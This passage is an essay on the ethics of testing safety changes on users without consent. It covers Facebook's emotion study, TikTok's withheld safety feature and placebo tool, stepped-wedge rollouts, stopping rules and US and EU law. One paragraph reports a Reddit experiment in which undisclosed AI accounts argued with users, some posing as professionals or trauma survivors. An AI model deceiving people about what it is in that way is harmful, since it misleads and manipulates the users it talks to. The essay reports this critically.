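Facebook hadn't asked any of these people whether they wanted to take part. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they opened an account. The journal soon published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

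Facebook's defenders replied, fairly, that its software already chose what people saw every day. They also said the effect was tiny, but an average change of one word in 1,000 could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that one person in 20 used 20 fewer positive words per 1,000 and nobody else changed. The researchers counted words and did not check on anyone's health, so they could not have noticed a depressed user getting worse. Facebook also had a commercial interest in the answer. Kramer later explained that the company had worried friends' negative posts might make people avoid the site.

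Researchers can sometimes study such effects without interfering. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues (2014) measured whether rain, which changed the mood of people's Facebook posts, also changed the posts of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. A chatbot developer might similarly learn something from a fault that switched off a safeguard in one region, but it can't rely on such accidents for every change it wants to test.

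### The trouble with asking first

Asking for consent can distort a trial. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which tested responses to abuse on a social network, argues that people might behave differently if they knew they were in a security study, and that those who agreed to join might not be typical. The researchers included only accounts that their classifiers flagged as abusive with high confidence. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, so up to one account in ten may have belonged to an innocent person.

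These reasons are stronger for abusive accounts than for distressed users. Abusers could use an announcement to evade the new measure, but people in distress have no such motive. Still, nobody should have to read a consent form in the middle of a crisis. The developer also can't recruit only people who are well. Excluding everyone who has ever mentioned suicide would leave out the people the change is meant for, and would still include others at risk who have never mentioned it.

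A company could ask all users in advance whether they would join safety trials, and tell participants afterwards what it tested. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches* recommends such a debriefing when advance disclosure would spoil the experiment. A company that would be ashamed to tell participants what it did probably shouldn't run the trial. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) accepts that the public interest can sometimes justify experiments without consent, and suggests that researchers try potentially harmful ones on simulated people instead of real users.

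Individual consent may not be enough when a trial affects a group. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments from an experiment on a Reddit debating forum, where undisclosed AI accounts argued with users, sometimes posing as professionals or trauma survivors. The organisers stopped the experiment after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected. The forum had rules against undisclosed automation, and one member could not have waived them for everyone else.

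### TikTok's control group

A more serious case began in 2021, when TikTok changed its recommendation software to stop people from getting long runs of similar, potentially harmful videos. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* that the company withheld this safety feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, including minors. According to an internal document, the company did this to balance safety with "the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users.

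TikTok assigned a 16-year-old boy to the control group in January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. About 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke the rules.

This can't tell us whether the new software would have saved him. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) quotes TikTok's defence that people in such tests "continued to receive the original experience", and the company denies that the tests made its platform less safe for them. The control group did get what everybody had before. But by then TikTok was giving the safer version to the other 90%, so it evidently didn't think the old one might protect people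 better, and the uncertainty it stated was about daily use.

In a letter to TikTok, the US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) accept that companies commonly test whether a safety measure works. They object to measuring how much the protection would reduce engagement, and to including minors in the test. Engagement data can be relevant to safety, since a fall in use might mean that distressed people are leaving without help. A company could keep the safety question separate from the commercial one by letting its safety staff decide whether to launch the measure before anyone on the product team sees the engagement figures.

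TikTok's document recommended limiting such control groups to under 1% of users and seven days, whereas this test had run for up to a year. One percent of users would be at least 1.8 million people, but that many people for a week is less than 1% of the exposure of 15 million people for a year.

### Borrowing from clinical trials

Under the principle of equipoise, medical researchers may randomise patients, and so withhold a treatment from some of them, only while experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. Experts are also uncertain about many questions in chatbot safety. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, disagreed about whether a chatbot should explicitly remind distressed users that it is an AI.

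A developer can combine equipoise with a rollout in random order, which trial designers call a stepped-wedge design. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 40 of them a week receive a dangerous reply. A change will either halve that number or double it. The developer gives the change to a random quarter of users in the first week, another quarter in the second, and so on, and compares people who have it with people who are still waiting. If it can stop a harmful rollout after two weeks, the dangerous replies over four weeks are:

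| Plan | Change halves the harm | Change doubles the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch to everyone, no comparison** | 80 | 320 |
| **Random order, a quarter each week** | 110 | 190 |
| **No launch** | 160 | 160 |

With these invented figures, launching immediately does the least harm on average if the developer is more than about 81% sure that the change helps. Not launching is best if the developer is less than about 38% sure, and the gradual rollout is best in between. If the change were harmful, two weeks would probably be long enough to notice, because people who had it would make up only 37.5% of users on average but receive about 60 of the 110 dangerous replies in that time.

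Rolling out a protection in random order also answers part of the objection that trials treat equal people unequally. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* makes this objection to trials that gave money to some poor households and not to others, which people in the control groups resented. When everyone eventually gets a protection that works, the inequality lasts only weeks. But the control group disappears too, so the rollout can't detect slow effects such as emotional dependence.

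Stopping rules limit the harm done during a trial. If two equal groups face the same risk, each serious incident is equally likely to occur in either. A developer might stop the trial if at least eight of the first ten incidents occur in the group with the new version. This rule would wrongly stop a harmless change about 5% of the time, and would stop a change that triples the risk about 53% of the time. Requiring nine incidents would lower those figures to 1% and 24%. The eight-incident rule is better because a needless pause does little harm. The developer also needs a reverse rule, which ends the trial and gives everyone the new version if at least eight of the ten incidents occur in the control group.

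This is harder with a chatbot than in a hospital, because the worst outcomes happen offline. TikTok reviewed the boy's account in March 2023, over a year after his death, and only after journalists asked about teenagers' safety. A chatbot developer therefore needs a rule based on something it can see within days, such as replies that encourage self-harm.

Someone also has to apply the rule. Large drug trials often have an independent committee that sees each group's results as they arrive and can recommend stopping. For a chatbot, the committee might be two clinicians and a statistician whose pay doesn't depend on the product. They would need to read some conversations, so the company would have to protect users' privacy. Slingshot AI, by contrast, monitors its own trials of the chatbot Ash. A former leader of TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg he hadn't known about the company's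 test, although he worked there at the time. He thought the control group was too large and should have excluded minors.

### What the law requires

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, applies mostly to studies that the federal government conducts or funds. A company that tests its own product with its own money is generally exempt, as Facebook was. Even when ethics review happens, it may not add much protection. For *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19*, a university board exempted an A/B test on Meta's platform, and the researchers didn't seek consent because they saw only aggregate statistics. A trial of replies to suicidal users could also report only aggregate statistics, but it would be far riskier for the people in it.

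European data-protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data, but it does not generally require companies to ask users before comparing two versions of a product. The EU's AI Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk systems, a category that excludes most general chatbots.

When a law requires a protection, a company can't withhold it from a control group. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), the 2025 state law SB 243 requires chatbot platforms to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. Under this law, a company could compare two adequate protocols, but it couldn't leave a control group without one.

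In June 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and sent it to the Senate. The text published by GovInfo would ban product research on users whom a platform knows to be minors, unless the research serves "solely" to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety, or another law requires it. A test like TikTok's, which also measured daily use, would probably fail that condition. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that this part of the bill applies only if the company knew a user's age or willfully disregarded it, which is harder to prove than that the company should have known. The ban also might not apply to stand-alone chatbots, because it covers the same platforms as the bill's online-safety rules, and chatbots have a separate chapter.

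Courts may settle some of these questions first. New York's lawsuit against TikTok covers the control group and a second set of tests. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) describes the second set. The state says that thousands of users, some of them minors, switched on a tool to reset their recommendations and got a version that did nothing. A product manager had allegedly objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control. Patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo, but these users believed the tool was working. TikTok denies New York's allegations in general and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

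The boy's parents also sued TikTok. A judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, and the parents have appealed. Chatbot companies may find that defence harder to use, because their own software writes the replies. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta. The TikTok document became public through litigation, so chatbot companies should expect that outsiders may read their reasons for testing a change on users.

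### Which changes to randomise

A company could sort its planned changes like this:

| Change | Randomise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Correcting a wrong crisis-line number** | No | No expert thinks the old version might be better |
| **A protection the law requires** | No | The control group would lack something it is entitled to |
| **A safety tool the user has switched on** | No | A fake version deceives someone who asked for protection |
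| **A filter against weapons advice** | No | Attackers can use accounts in the control group, and misuse is too rare to measure |
| **Two wordings of a crisis reply** | Yes | Clinicians disagree, and both groups get help |
| **A slightly looser biology filter** | Yes, if red-teaming finds it equally safe | The trial measures inconvenience, which the company can quickly reverse |
| **Interrupting very long conversations** | Yes, in random order | It might help people or drive them away |

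Minors are hard to place in this table. If a company excludes them from every trial, it will eventually give them changes tested only on adults, and a teenager may react differently to a blunt question about suicide. The company could reasonably test the change on adults first, then have specialists in adolescent mental health judge the replies. If the specialists still can't say which version is better for teenagers, the company could introduce the change to teenagers in random order, with a stricter stopping rule and without measuring how long they stay.
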